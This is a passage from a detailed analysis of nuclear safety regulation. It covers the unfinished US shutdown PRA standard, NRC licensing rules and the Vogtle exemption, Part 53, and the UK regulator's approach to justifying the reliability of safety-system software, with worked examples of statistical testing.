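*Standards Committee Report of Activities* (Murdoch and Gayler, 2025) lists the standard under its new name, RA-S-1.6, as still in trial use. Seven outside groups had used it by then. The writing group was meeting every two weeks and had drafted several parts of the new version, while other specialists worked on the parts about earthquakes, wind and floods. It is unclear whether the 2026 ballot has taken place, and the standard appears to be still in trial use as of October 2026.

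Trial use does not always last this long. The standard for Level 2 PRAs, which follow an accident from core damage to the release of radioactive material, was also approved for trial use in 2014. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS issues standard for nuclear power plant applications* (2024) announced the final version, published in June 2024 after substantial revision. The standard for Level 3 PRAs, which estimate the harm a release does to people and the environment, was issued for trial use in 2017 and became final in 2025, after what Murdoch and Gayler count as 20 years of work. The Level 2 group had been meeting weekly and did not have to decide how to divide an outage into operating states. Its final standard refers users to the LPSD standard for accidents that begin in shutdown, so part of its scope still depends on a trial-use document.

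The delay also affects newer reactors. The committee does not plan to issue the next edition of its PRA standard for reactors not cooled by ordinary water until the shutdown, Level 2 and Level 3 standards are all final. It estimates this will happen in 2027.

### How the two sides' predictions turned out

McGaffigan was right that the NRC would not reach Phase 3. The deadline passed without even a trial version of the shutdown standard, and almost eighteen years later the guidance for an all-purpose PRA is still incomplete. The condition the commissioners set in 2004 for ending Phase 1 applications has therefore not been fully met.

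A tougher rule might not have produced the standard. It would have given operators a reason to want one, and Wakefield's account suggests that the committee's work suffered partly because they had little reason to. But it would not have supplied the missing data on human error. McGaffigan's estimate of three to five years also looks optimistic, since the committee needed more than ten to agree on a trial version. NRC staff could have reviewed each PRA without a standard, as he proposed, but that would have taken a lot of specialist time. Operators could also have declined to use the rules. The Nuclear Energy Institute had told the NRC that requiring high-quality PRAs would make 50.69 unviable, and McGaffigan's vote contains no figures showing that the savings would have outweighed the cost.

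The majority can point to the 2009 standard for reactors at power, which was approved about a month after the Phase 3 deadline and covered fires, floods and earthquakes, three of the four subjects the Commission had listed as missing. Operators kept using PRAs in the meantime. If the rule had required everything at once, they might have had to wait for the shutdown standard before using any PRAs.

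### What plants and the NRC used instead

Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's general guide to using PRA for licence changes, allowed for a missing standard from the start. In a passage Travers quotes, it tells operators to address all operating modes, but says they need not have a PRA for each one and that "a qualitative treatment" may often be enough.

Plants already had qualitative methods for managing outages. A plant might list what keeps the fuel safe, such as cooling, water and electrical power, and require a set number of working sources of each before a maintenance job can begin. If a job would leave only one source of power, managers can postpone it or bring in a spare generator. By 2000, more than half of US operators were supplementing such methods with some quantitative analysis. NRC staff thought the methods had been very successful at keeping outages safe but needed additions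 before anyone could use them to justify licence changes.

One reason is that the results are hard to combine. A plan might leave cooling well protected and electrical power poorly protected, and a reviewer has to decide what this means for the plant as a whole. More than half of the comments Wakefield reports were on the trial LPSD standard's part on qualitative assessment. One owners' group asked for research on how to draw an overall conclusion from the separate results. It also asked how to deal with a series of plant changes that are each too small to matter but might matter together.

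Another substitute is a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation. Operators can also use one when they have no earthquake model. In 2000, NRC staff planned to judge the seriousness of inspection findings during shutdown with a conservative screening method of this kind, and to switch to a more realistic method if necessary. Bounding analysis works best when the risk is small, because an operator cannot tell whether a high result comes from the plant or from the pessimistic assumptions.

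An operator can also reduce the analysis it needs by limiting what it asks for. Vietti-Cook gave the example of sorting equipment under the 50.69 rule. Sorting all of a plant's equipment could require extensive analysis, but an operator that sorts one system at a time can leave out of its analysis the modes and causes that do not affect that system.

When none of this is enough, NRC staff have to examine the shutdown analysis themselves. *Technical Challenges Associated with Shutdown Risk when Licensing Advanced Light Water Reactors* (Pohida and Mitman) describes how the staff did this for companies seeking approval of new reactor designs. The companies had to submit information from a PRA, which the NRC expected to cover shutdown, but they had no final standard to follow and had not yet written detailed outage procedures.

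Before turning to the numbers, the reviewers asked how workers would drain the cooling system, where each opening would be, where the water-level gauges connected to the pipes, and how long the water would take to boil if cooling failed. After answering, applicants typically added or redefined operating states, causes of accidents, and steps in the accident sequences.

One problem concerned designs that rely on gravity to feed water into the reactor from a higher tank. If cooling fails while the system is open only at the top of the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the reactor's pipes, steam from the boiling water can carry water up into the pressurizer and hold it there. The weight of that water can stop the gravity feed, and the gauge may show plenty of water while the level around the fuel is falling. Some applicants added a lower opening, and others stopped counting on gravity feed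 in that situation. A peer reviewer with a checklist might have confirmed that the PRA included gravity feed without discovering that it would not work.

### The NRC's estimate for one plant

The NRC has also done its own shutdown PRA as part of a study of all the radiological risks at one site with two reactors. Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, a draft that the agency released for comment in September 2025. They estimated a core damage frequency in shutdown of 13 per million years for one reactor as it was in 2012. US plants have since added portable equipment and procedures for long power cuts, known as FLEX. With these included, the estimate fell to 6.3 per million years.

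Loss of power from the grid accounted for nearly 70% of the 2012 figure. The next largest contributor, at 10%, was draining too much water while lowering the level to the middle of the main coolant pipes, a condition called midloop. Midloop leaves less water to boil away, so workers have little time to notice a problem and respond.

Surprisingly, the two operating states that contributed most to the risk were ones in which workers had flooded the area above the reactor to move fuel. The extra water makes an accident develop slowly, but the model assumed that a good deal of equipment would be out of service for maintenance. These two states accounted for about 45% of the risk in the 2012 version and 24% with FLEX. Pohida and Mitman had estimated from earlier PRAs of similar reactors that drained conditions accounted for roughly 80% of the risk. An analyst who relied on that figure and modelled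 only drained conditions at this plant would have missed a large part of the risk.

The benefit of FLEX is uncertain because the analysts used expert judgement to set its chance of failure at 30%. They used the same figure for a backup cooling method that applies in some operating states. With both at 30%, the reduction in core damage frequency is 49%, but it would be 37% if both failed half the time and 66% if both always worked.

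The estimated risks of death to people nearby were well within the NRC's safety goals, but the margins for core damage and large early releases were noticeably smaller. The study did not calculate the shutdown risk from fires, earthquakes or other external hazards. The NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 5)* (2025) notes that margins may differ at other plants. The study shows that specialists can produce a shutdown PRA without a final standard, but it does not give other operators an accepted method because Wood and colleagues warn against treating their approaches as endorsed for regulatory use.

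### When the missing risk changes the review

Guide 1.174 sorts proposed changes by how much they would increase core damage frequency. The NRC calls an increase below one per million years (10⁻⁶ per year) very small, and will normally consider it without a calculation of the plant's total core damage frequency. For an increase between one and ten per million years, the operator must reasonably show that the total is below 100 per million years. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases. The guide also sets thresholds for large early releases, each ten times lower. The thresholds determine how much the operator has to show, but they are not strict limits, because the staff also weigh safety margins and backup protection.

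Suppose an operator wants to test a cooling pump less often. The operator's PRA covers only power operation and gives an increase of 0.7 per million years (7 × 10⁻⁷ per year), which is below the first line. The pump also cools the reactor in shutdown, where less frequent testing adds another 0.6 that nobody has modelled. The true increase is 1.3 per million years, so the request falls in the category that needs more evidence. An extra 0.6 is plausible because it would raise the draft study's 2012 estimate for shutdown by only about 5%, or the estimate with FLEX by about 10%.

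The operator would then have to show that the plant's total risk is low enough, and the lack of a shutdown model could again affect the result. If the plant's core damage frequency at power is 90 per million years, it appears to be under the limit of 100, but adding 13 for shutdown brings the total to 103.

The substitutes help to different degrees. The operator could keep the old testing schedule for any pump it will need in an outage, which would remove most of the shutdown increase. It could also do a bounding analysis. If this gives a shutdown increase of no more than 0.2, the total stays below the line, but if it gives 4, the operator has to go through the fuller review or build a better model. A qualitative argument is the weakest option here. The operator might point out that two other pumps would be available in an outage and conclude that the effect is small. But after the increase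 at power, the total can rise by only another 0.3, and the reviewer cannot tell from a description of the backup pumps whether the shutdown increase is 0.2 or 0.6.

The Commission's 2003 plan would have the operator quantify shutdown risk if that risk could substantially change the decision. In this case it does, but the operator would need at least a rough estimate of the risk to know that.

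## New US reactors and duties that depend on which standards exist

The operator in that example could keep its old testing schedule and never build a shutdown model. A company that builds a reactor under a combined licence has less freedom, because the regulation 10 CFR 50.71(h) requires it to have a PRA. What the PRA must cover depends on which standards the NRC has endorsed by certain dates.

### How the duty grows

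The company must have a Level 1 and a Level 2 PRA by the date on which it plans to load the first fuel. These must cover the subjects that have an endorsed standard one year before that date. The NRC then requires an upgrade every four years until the reactor closes permanently, and each upgrade must cover the subjects that have an endorsed standard one year before it is due. The company can leave out subjects without an endorsed standard only until it applies to renew its licence.

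Shutdown is the main gap for water-cooled reactors. The US standard for it is still in trial use, and the NRC does not appear to have endorsed it, so a company that loads fuel today can leave shutdown out. Once the NRC endorses a shutdown standard, the duty will expand to cover shutdown without any change to the regulation. The NRC therefore has some of the leverage over new plants that McGaffigan thought it was giving up over old ones, but it can use that leverage only when a committee finishes a standard.

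The company running a reactor already in operation would have between one and five years after the endorsement to model shutdown. It would have one year if the endorsement came a day before the cut-off for an upgrade. If the endorsement came a day after the cut-off, the company could wait until the next upgrade, four years later.

A company also needs a PRA earlier, because its licence application must describe one and give the results. NRC's *Assessing the Technical Adequacy of the Advanced Light-Water Reactor Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016) explains how to use the 2009 standard at this stage. Capability Category I is generally enough. A company seeking only design certification does not need a peer review, and outside reviewers are unlikely to know a new design in detail anyway.

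The agency also warned that the standard lets analysts drop a hazard if its estimated risk is below a threshold suited to older reactors. A newer design's total risk can be far below that threshold. Suppose the threshold is one accident per million years, and the risks included in a new reactor's PRA add up to 0.05 accidents per million years. Analysts could drop a hazard that contributes 0.5, ten times as much as everything they kept.

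### The Vogtle exemption

The one-year rule affected Southern Nuclear while it was building Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, both AP1000 pressurized-water reactors. The company was preparing their PRA to the standards in Revision 2 of Regulatory Guide 1.200, from March 2009. If the NRC issued the next revision more than a year before one or both units loaded fuel, the PRA might have to cover new events or modes. On 27 June 2018 the company asked the NRC to keep the duty tied to Revision 2. NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc., Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2018) records that the agency agreed on 26 October.

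Revision 2 endorsed the 2009 PRA standard, so the PRA had to cover accidents at power, whether caused by events inside the plant or by external hazards. It did not have to cover accidents during shutdown. For some external hazards, Southern Nuclear could use a simple pessimistic estimate or show that they were too small to matter. The standard's rules for these two methods did not cover earthquakes or fires inside the plant.

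At the application stage, applicants could assess earthquakes with a margin analysis, which estimates how strong an earthquake the plant would very probably survive. The probabilistic risk assessment due at fuel loading took more work because it had to estimate how often earthquakes would damage the core. A margin analysis was not enough at that stage because the NRC had not endorsed the part of the standard that covered it.

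The NRC can grant an exemption if it is lawful, creates no undue risk to the public, is consistent with national security, and involves special circumstances. The agency found two such circumstances here. First, a PRA built to Revision 2 would serve the rule's purpose, which is to make sure the company has a PRA that accurately models the plant before the reactor starts. Second, complying with the rule would cause hardship. Updating the model, getting it peer reviewed, resolving the findings and walking through the plant would probably take more than a year, which could delay fuel loading with no significant benefit to safety.

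On the risk to the public, the NRC argued that the exemption changed no equipment and that the designers had already used the PRA done for the design's certification. The equipment argument is weak because it would equally justify having no PRA at all. Companies do PRAs partly to find weaknesses that lead them to change equipment or procedures. The NRC's stronger point was that the exemption was temporary. Southern Nuclear still had to upgrade the PRA on the normal schedule, using whatever standards the NRC had endorsed by then.

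The NRC issued Revision 3 in December 2020. Unit 3 loaded fuel in October 2022 and Unit 4 in August 2023, so the new revision would have applied to both. But Revision 3 endorsed the same 2009 edition and added no operating modes, so the exemption probably made little difference to what the PRA covered, although nobody could be sure of that in 2018. If the four years run from fuel loading, Unit 3's first upgrade is due in October 2026. The cut-off for that upgrade passed in October 2025, apparently without an endorsed shutdown standard.

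### Planning for a date that moves

The one-year rule is hard to plan for because the work can take longer than the notice a company gets. Suppose a company plans to load fuel on 1 March 2030, so the cut-off is 1 March 2029. The NRC endorses a shutdown standard in February 2029. The company needs 20 months to model shutdown, go through peer review and correct the errors, so the PRA will be ready in October 2030 and the reactor will stand idle for seven months.

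If the endorsement comes in April 2029 instead, the company can wait until the first upgrade to cover shutdown. But if a construction problem in January 2030 delays fuel loading to June, the cut-off moves to June 2029 and the April endorsement counts. On a plain reading of the rule, the company then has five months to do 20 months of work. Two identical reactors on one site can also have different duties if an endorsement falls between their cut-off dates.

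A company can protect itself by modelling shutdown early to the trial standard, but it may have to redo some of the work if the final version differs. It can also ask for an exemption, as Southern Nuclear did. A company close to loading fuel benefits if a standard is late, and its engineers may sit on the committee writing it. Nothing in Wakefield's account suggests that such a conflict of interest slowed the shutdown standard.

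### Proposals to fix the date earlier

In *Alignment of Licensing Processes and Lessons Learned from New Reactor Licensing* (2022), NRC staff proposed using the standards that exist when a company applies for a construction permit or combined licence. They also proposed extending PRA requirements to 10 CFR Part 50, the older licensing route, in which a company first gets a construction permit and later an operating licence. Part 50 did not require applicants to submit PRA information, although the NRC stated in its policies that it expected new designs to have one.

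Staff had considered other dates in NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), a working draft that had not been through management or legal review. The draft applied the standards in place when the agency issues the permit or combined licence. It also gave companies five years from first fuel loading, or from the endorsement of a new standard, to finish an upgrade. This would have avoided giving companies only a year's notice for work that takes longer.

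In November 2024, the commissioners chose yet another cut-off date: the day the NRC issues the operating licence or combined licence (Safford, 2024, *Staff Requirements*). They approved this as part of a proposed rule, but told staff not to publish the rule until they had considered how much flexibility companies should have to change an approved design during construction and operation.

At Vogtle, the choice of date would probably have affected what the first PRA had to cover. Southern Nuclear applied for the licences in March 2008, a year before the NRC endorsed the 2009 standard. Under the staff's June 2022 proposal, the first PRA could probably have left out fires and earthquakes. The NRC issued the licences in February 2012, when Revision 2 was in force, so the commissioners' version would have given the same result as the exemption without anyone having to request one.

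Their version works less well under Part 50, where a company normally gets its operating licence near the end of construction, shortly before it loads fuel. A cut-off on the day the licence is issued could give the company even less notice than the present rule gives a combined licence holder. The staff's versions avoided this by tying the cut-off to the construction permit.

### What the 2026 rewrite would change

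In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a rewrite of its reactor licensing rules, including Part 50 and Part 52, which governs combined licences. The summary of major provisions in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) includes no new cut-off date for 50.71(h), so the one-year clause seems likely to survive, though the summary of a 553-page proposal may leave out smaller amendments.

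The proposal would still make PRAs more important. Companies can already make some changes to a plant without NRC approval if the changes cause no more than a minimal increase in the chance of an accident or malfunction. The proposal would let them use numerical risk results to show this. They could also change some methods of analysis without the NRC review now required, provided they had an acceptable programme for testing their models and quantifying the uncertainty. An operating mode missing from the PRA would then matter more, because NRC staff might not see the individual analysis before the company acted on it.

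| Version of the clause | Cut-off for the first PRA | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Present rule | One year before scheduled fuel loading | In force |
| Vogtle exemption, 2018 | Standards endorsed in Revision 2 | Final, for Units 3 and 4 only |
| Staff proposal, June 2022 | Application for a construction permit or combined licence | Replaced by the commissioners' version |
| Commissioners' version, November 2024 | Issue of the operating or combined licence | Not in force; publication paused in 2024 |
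| Rewrite, July 2026 | No change among the major provisions | Proposed |

POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reported that NRC chairman Ho Nieh hoped the commissioners would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Nieh also called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable". That reasonably describes how a company would see the Vogtle case, since the company had to commit to a scope for its PRA before it knew whether the NRC would agree.

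The NRC has finalised a narrower change to Part 50. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* (2026), the change lets applicants use results from government reactor demonstrations if they identify how the commercial plant differs.

### A broader standard for reactors without water cooling

The PRA standard for new designs cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal, RA-S-1.4-2021, already covers what the 2009 standard leaves out. It applies to every hazard, every operating state, including shutdown, and every source of radioactive material at the plant, such as spent fuel or the equipment that reprocesses fuel for a molten-salt reactor. It also covers an accident from its cause to the radiation dose people receive, whereas water-cooled reactors have separate standards for Levels 1, 2 and 3.

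Core damage is not always a useful measure of risk. In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is liquid in normal operation, so melted fuel does not indicate an accident. The NRC describes two measures that work for any design: the risk that a person living within a mile of the site dies soon after an accident, and the risk that a person living within ten miles later dies of cancer.

A committee finished a standard covering shutdown for reactors with little operating experience before one for the reactors that make up the US fleet. This was possible because a standard can require an analysis without supplying the data for it. Analysts working on a new type of reactor will usually have even less data on outages than those working on existing plants.

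In Regulatory Guide 1.247, the NRC endorsed RA-S-1.4 with exceptions and the Nuclear Energy Institute's peer-review procedure for it without exceptions. The PRA for a licence must always include earthquakes, but applicants can leave out other hazards if they justify doing so. The guide does not apply to the risks of assembling a reactor in a factory or transporting it to its site, which matter for small reactors that arrive already fuelled.

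### What trial status means

The two-year trial of Guide 1.247 began in May 2022. That October the NRC answered the public comments and made no changes. According to an NRC web page, staff decided in early 2024 to extend the trial to learn from uses of the guide such as peer reviews. But the NRC notice that reissued the guide in August 2026 gives May 2024 as the end of the trial. If the new three-year trial runs on schedule, it will end in October 2029, more than seven years after the first one began, and the final guide will come after that.

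An applicant that follows the guide can already expect a less detailed review, as with an ordinary endorsement, but the NRC may withdraw staff positions or add new ones after the trial. Changes made before the guide becomes final do not count as backfits, so the NRC does not have to justify them under the rule that limits new demands on licensed plants.

NRC staff can use Guide 1.247 in licensing, inspection and enforcement while they find out whether it works. The NRC said it put similar wording in an earlier trial guide on probabilistic risk assessment so that staff could use what they learned from the trial applications. The staff do not intend to use Guide 1.247 to reopen approvals already granted under Part 52, so the risk that the NRC will change its position falls mainly on companies whose applications are still under review.

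Suppose a company applies for a combined licence for a molten-salt reactor in 2027. Its analysts leave out high winds because the reactor is underground, and the peer reviewers agree. While preparing the final guide, NRC staff decide that the analysts overlooked the cooling equipment above ground. If the company already has its licence, the staff do not intend to use the guide to reopen it. If the application is still under review, the staff can ask for a wind analysis, and the company cannot cite their earlier position in the trial guide to argue that the request is a backfit.

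It is less clear whether a trial endorsement counts under 50.71(h). The NRC lists the clause among the regulations that apply to these reactors, which suggests it might. If it does, a company with a combined licence for a molten-salt reactor would need a PRA covering shutdown before it loaded fuel, which Southern Nuclear did not need. If it does not, the company would still have to develop a PRA, but the clause would not require the PRA to cover any particular events or modes until the NRC issued a final endorsement or the company applied to renew its licence.

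### Risk analysis under Part 53

The NRC published a final rule on 30 March 2026 creating Part 53, a voluntary alternative to Parts 50 and 52. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that PRA mostly supplements other analyses under the older parts, but under Part 53 it is central to deciding how important each piece of equipment is to safety and to planning for emergencies and security. The NRC expects the PRA to cover internal events, external hazards, the effects of having several reactor modules together, and the risks of new fuels, coolants or layouts. Applicants propose their own risk measures, targets and suitable methods of analysis.

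The draft rule drew objections for requiring too much analysis. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) asked the NRC to replace the "all hazards" PRA with a "risk evaluation", so that companies could use a wider range of methods. It also wanted details moved from the rule into guidance, which the NRC could develop as it and applicants gained experience. This would make the rule more flexible, but applicants would depend more on the guidance. For reactors without water cooling, the main guide on PRA is still in trial use.

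The more a safety case relies on a PRA, the more applicants have to do to show that the PRA is good enough, as NRC staff noted in a draft paper on an earlier licensing method for such reactors. An operator of an existing plant can often narrow its request to fit the PRA it has. A Part 53 applicant has much less room to do this because it needs the PRA to decide which equipment to treat as important.

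According to Campbell, the rule itself sets the scope of the analysis, so a late standard does not reduce what a Part 53 applicant has to analyse. The July 2026 proposal would also amend Part 53, so companies that choose this route may face changes to the rule within a year of its publication.

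## British nuclear software and judgment by the regulator's own principles

Part 53 lets US applicants propose their own methods of analysis, and all British nuclear regulation works in much the same way. The operator makes the safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges it against its own principles. The US regulator endorses standards, whereas ONR treats them as evidence of good practice. An operator that has followed a standard therefore still has to show the result is safe enough. This matters a great deal for computer-based protection systems, because following a software standard does not show how often the software will fail.

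### The duty to reduce risk

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually call reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Even an operator whose plant meets every standard must therefore fit a cheap extra valve if it would prevent a serious accident.

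Nuclear operators also need a site licence, and ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to it, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case that identifies the limits the plant must stay within.

The current edition of ONR's Safety Assessment Principles dates from 2014, and ONR (2026) published a full rewrite for consultation on 27 July. The draft sets two levels for an individual's risk of dying from a radiation accident at a site. ONR regards a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and may consider shutting the plant down. Inspectors should not ask for improvements if a credible estimate puts the risk below 1 in a million a year. Between the two levels, the operator and the inspector discuss what else would be reasonably practicable. The levels have no legal status, so the duty to reduce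 risk applies even below the lower one.

The draft also calls for operators to use nuclear standards for the most important equipment or justify using others. If there is no established standard, they should adapt the approach used for similar equipment of comparable importance to safety. They can also use experience, tests or analysis to show that the equipment will do its job.

### Why a software standard is not enough

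A reactor protection system monitors conditions such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they become dangerous. Simple hardware mostly fails at random. Two relays seldom fail at the same moment, so adding a second relay makes the system more reliable. Software fails whenever its inputs trigger a mistake in the specification or the code, so four channels running the same program can all fail together.

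Standards such as IEC 60880, which covers the most important nuclear software, set out good ways to develop and check a program. Following them should reduce mistakes, but it cannot show how many remain or how often a real emergency would trigger one. In a common position published by ONR, nuclear regulators say existing standards give only "some guidance" on assessing how developers specified, designed and coded the software. They also agree that testing the finished code is not enough.

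ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, advises that without a robust justification, an operator should claim a reliability no better than about three failures in every ten demands, meaning occasions when the system has to act.

Operators might try to get around this by combining several systems. Three control systems that each fail on 30% of demands would fail together on only 2.7% if their failures were independent. ONR warns inspectors about such claims because the systems may share a fault. The combined failure rate claimed for low-integrity systems of this kind should be no lower than about 10% of demands.

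To claim more for a single system, the operator has to provide evidence suited to its class, which reflects its importance to safety.

| Class of system | Claim ONR accepts initially | Best claim with further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

Even the initial claims depend on the operator having used the development and checking techniques ONR expects for the class. ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the best claim anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Its references for this limit include *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a 1998 report by a British study group. ONR would consider a lower figure if software engineering improved enough to support it.

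### Production excellence and independent confidence-building

ONR expects two kinds of evidence. The first, "production excellence", shows that the supplier developed the system well, from the first specification to the final tests on site. The supplier should apply current standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check that it meets its specification.

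Standards are most useful in assessing how the software was produced. ONR does not make them mandatory, but it says that evidence of using them systematically greatly helps the operator's case, as long as the operator justifies each departure. If the assessment reveals a weakness in production, the operator has to compensate for it. For example, if the supplier kept poor records of its code reviews, the operator might commission a new analysis of the code.

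The second kind of evidence comes from "independent confidence-building measures". A team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably using different methods from the supplier's. It may use static analysis, which looks for faults in the source code without running the program. It also checks the development process and the supplier's tests. If the operator has used static analysis to compensate for a weakness in how the software was produced, the independent team should use something suitably different, such as another analysis tool.

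Strong evidence of one kind can reduce how much ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. Suppose the independent team finds thirty coding errors in software from a supplier with excellent records. The process that let those errors through may have let others through, so ONR expects the operator to correct the thirty, re-examine the process thoroughly, look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

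### How many failure-free tests?

Statistical testing gives the most direct evidence for a numerical claim. Testers simulate many demands, chosen at random to match those the system would face in service, and count the failures.

Suppose an operator wants to show that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the system has a 99.9% chance of passing any one test. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so 1,000 successes would be weak evidence. For 99% confidence, the operator needs enough tests that a system with this failure rate would have at most a 1% chance of passing them all.

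If *p* is the failure probability and *n* the number of tests, the condition is (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.01. This gives *n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 4.6/*p*. A claim of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 4,600 tests without a failure, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 46,000, the figure ONR gives. At ten minutes per test, 4,600 tests take about a month and 46,000 take almost eleven months.

The number of tests needed also depends heavily on the required confidence. A probabilistic risk assessment normally uses best estimates, for which 50% confidence may be enough. The claim of 1 in 10,000 then needs only about 7,000 tests. For the main justification of the system, ONR expects 95% to 99% confidence.

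A system that fails on average once in 10,000 demands is ten times better than the claim, but it still has about a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,600 tests. After a failure, the developers have to correct the fault and test the revised version. Strictly, the count of successful tests then restarts, because the earlier successes came from a different program.

The calculation assumes the tests are representative of real demands. Suppose 1% of real demands involve a burst pipe together with a power cut, and the software fails every time. If the testers leave out this combination, the software can pass all 46,000 tests and still fail once in every 100 real demands. Running more of the same tests would not reveal the problem.

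The tests must also be independent, so that one result does not affect the next. Testers have to return the system to the same state before each test. This makes the calculation valid, but it could hide a fault that appears only after months of continuous running. Testers also need a reliable way to decide whether each response was correct, which ONR says can be difficult. The method does not work for systems that control the plant continuously, because they do not receive separate demands that testers can count.

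### Sizewell B's two protection systems

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system that uses simpler hardware. According to ONR, justifying their combined reliability was a major issue in the reactor's design and construction. The two systems were required to fail together no more than once in ten million demands.

Nobody could have tested directly for a rate of one failure in ten million demands, because that would take about 46 million failure-free tests, or more than 800 years at ten minutes each. The justification instead divided the requirement between the systems. ONR describes a typical split of one failure in 1,000 demands for the primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary, which multiply to one in ten million. The computer-based system therefore had the less demanding claim. Supporting that claim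 at 99% confidence would take about 4,600 tests today.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems fail independently, and the justification relied on the secondary system being simple and hardware-based. If both systems had used software, and the two teams had misunderstood the same line of the specification, that mistake could have defeated both systems on the same demand. If this happened once in 100,000 demands, each system could still meet its own claim, but together they would miss the requirement by a factor of at least 100.

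Where a single system's limit of 1 in 10,000 is not enough and a failure could cause a large release of radioactive material, ONR expects a simple hardware-based secondary system. ONR says that, despite significant research, it is still an open question how to show that two complex computer-based systems will not tend to fail on the same demands. It may accept two different computer-based systems as a special case, if each passes the two-part test and the operator provides an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail.

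Sizewell B's designers thus avoided a problem that nobody knew how to solve. This adds the work of building and maintaining a second technology, but nobody has to wait for better research or a new standard.

A later application used the same two-part test. EDF and Areva, the companies behind the UK EPR reactor design, produced the first version of a chapter on its control systems in January 2008. According to the revision history in EDF Energy (2012), the fourth version, in March 2011, added a section on how the companies would justify the software. That section covered production excellence, independent confidence-building and statistical testing. EDF is now building two reactors of this design at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

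### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. A safety case is supposed to start from the assumption that the aircraft is unsafe, but the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, and the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

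Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". He also wanted them to be short, in proportion to the risk, easy to understand, and written as far as possible by the organisation that runs the equipment.

ONR's new guide on safety cases has an appendix on the Nimrod case's shortcomings and "traps". ONR announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that this guide replaces two older ones. It wants safety cases to be practical documents that operators use to run their plants, rather than produce mainly for the regulator. But ONR also presents the change as a response to a government review of nuclear regulation that sought simpler safety cases, and mentions building new plants faster and at lower cost.

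The draft principles make similar changes. The people directly responsible for safety should own the safety case, and it should explain how staff will put its requirements into practice. ONR also addresses AI-generated text, which could make a long and unconvincing safety case very easy to produce. The owner should check that AI-generated material is fit for purpose and tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis.

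Shorter safety cases should be easier to use, but a ten-page safety case can rest on the same false assumption as a thousand-page one. For software, independent confidence-building offers better protection because an outside team examines and tests the product itself, and the test results don't depend on how well the safety case is written.

### Expert staff and predictability

Such checks need many skilled people. For a Class 1 system, the supplier needs testers who did not design it, and the operator needs an independent team to examine the finished product. Other specialists, independent of that team, must judge whether its checks were rigorous enough. ONR needs inspectors who understand the software well enough to question all of these people. The operator may also have to persuade a supplier to hand over source code, which can be difficult if the instrument is sold mainly to other industries.

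ONR requires less of this work for less important systems. A design review may be enough for Class 3 software, whereas Class 1 software would need several kinds of code analysis. For the weakest claims, operators may be able to rely on information published by an accredited test house for the production side of the case, but they still have to check that the test house's methods were suitable and that its results apply to the intended use.

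The other drawback is that operators can't be sure what ONR will accept. ONR advises inspectors to discuss the outline of the safety case early and to agree on techniques that will stay fixed for the whole project. But if a new safety measure could significantly improve the plant, ONR may ask whether adopting it is reasonably practicable. Operators can look at earlier safety cases, although ONR warns that its expectations of particular techniques may change.

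The government is trying to make these judgements more predictable. Nuclear Engineering International reported that officials, regulators and industry had jointly written nine principles for applying ALARP and the similar test used in environmental regulation.

The rewrite of ONR's principles could make software safety cases less predictable, at least for a while. The current principle on computer-based safety systems highly recommends statistical testing and describes production excellence and independent confidence-building in detail. The draft replaces it with a few sentences on good production and independent assessment, and does not mention statistical testing. The details may remain in the software guide, which is due for review in December 2026. ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) says the final principles should appear that same month.

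Because ONR writes its own principles, it can revise them much faster than a standards committee could. The consultation lasted eight weeks, and ONR plans to publish the final text about five months after the draft. ONR has to consider the comments it receives but, unlike a committee, doesn't have to win a ballot. For example, it needs no vote to adopt the draft's proposal to raise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts the annual radiation dose to people off-site below which inspectors stop asking for improvements. ONR explains that it considered doses around existing sites, modern designs and how accurately such small doses can be measured.

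## Automated vehicles and safety cases required by law

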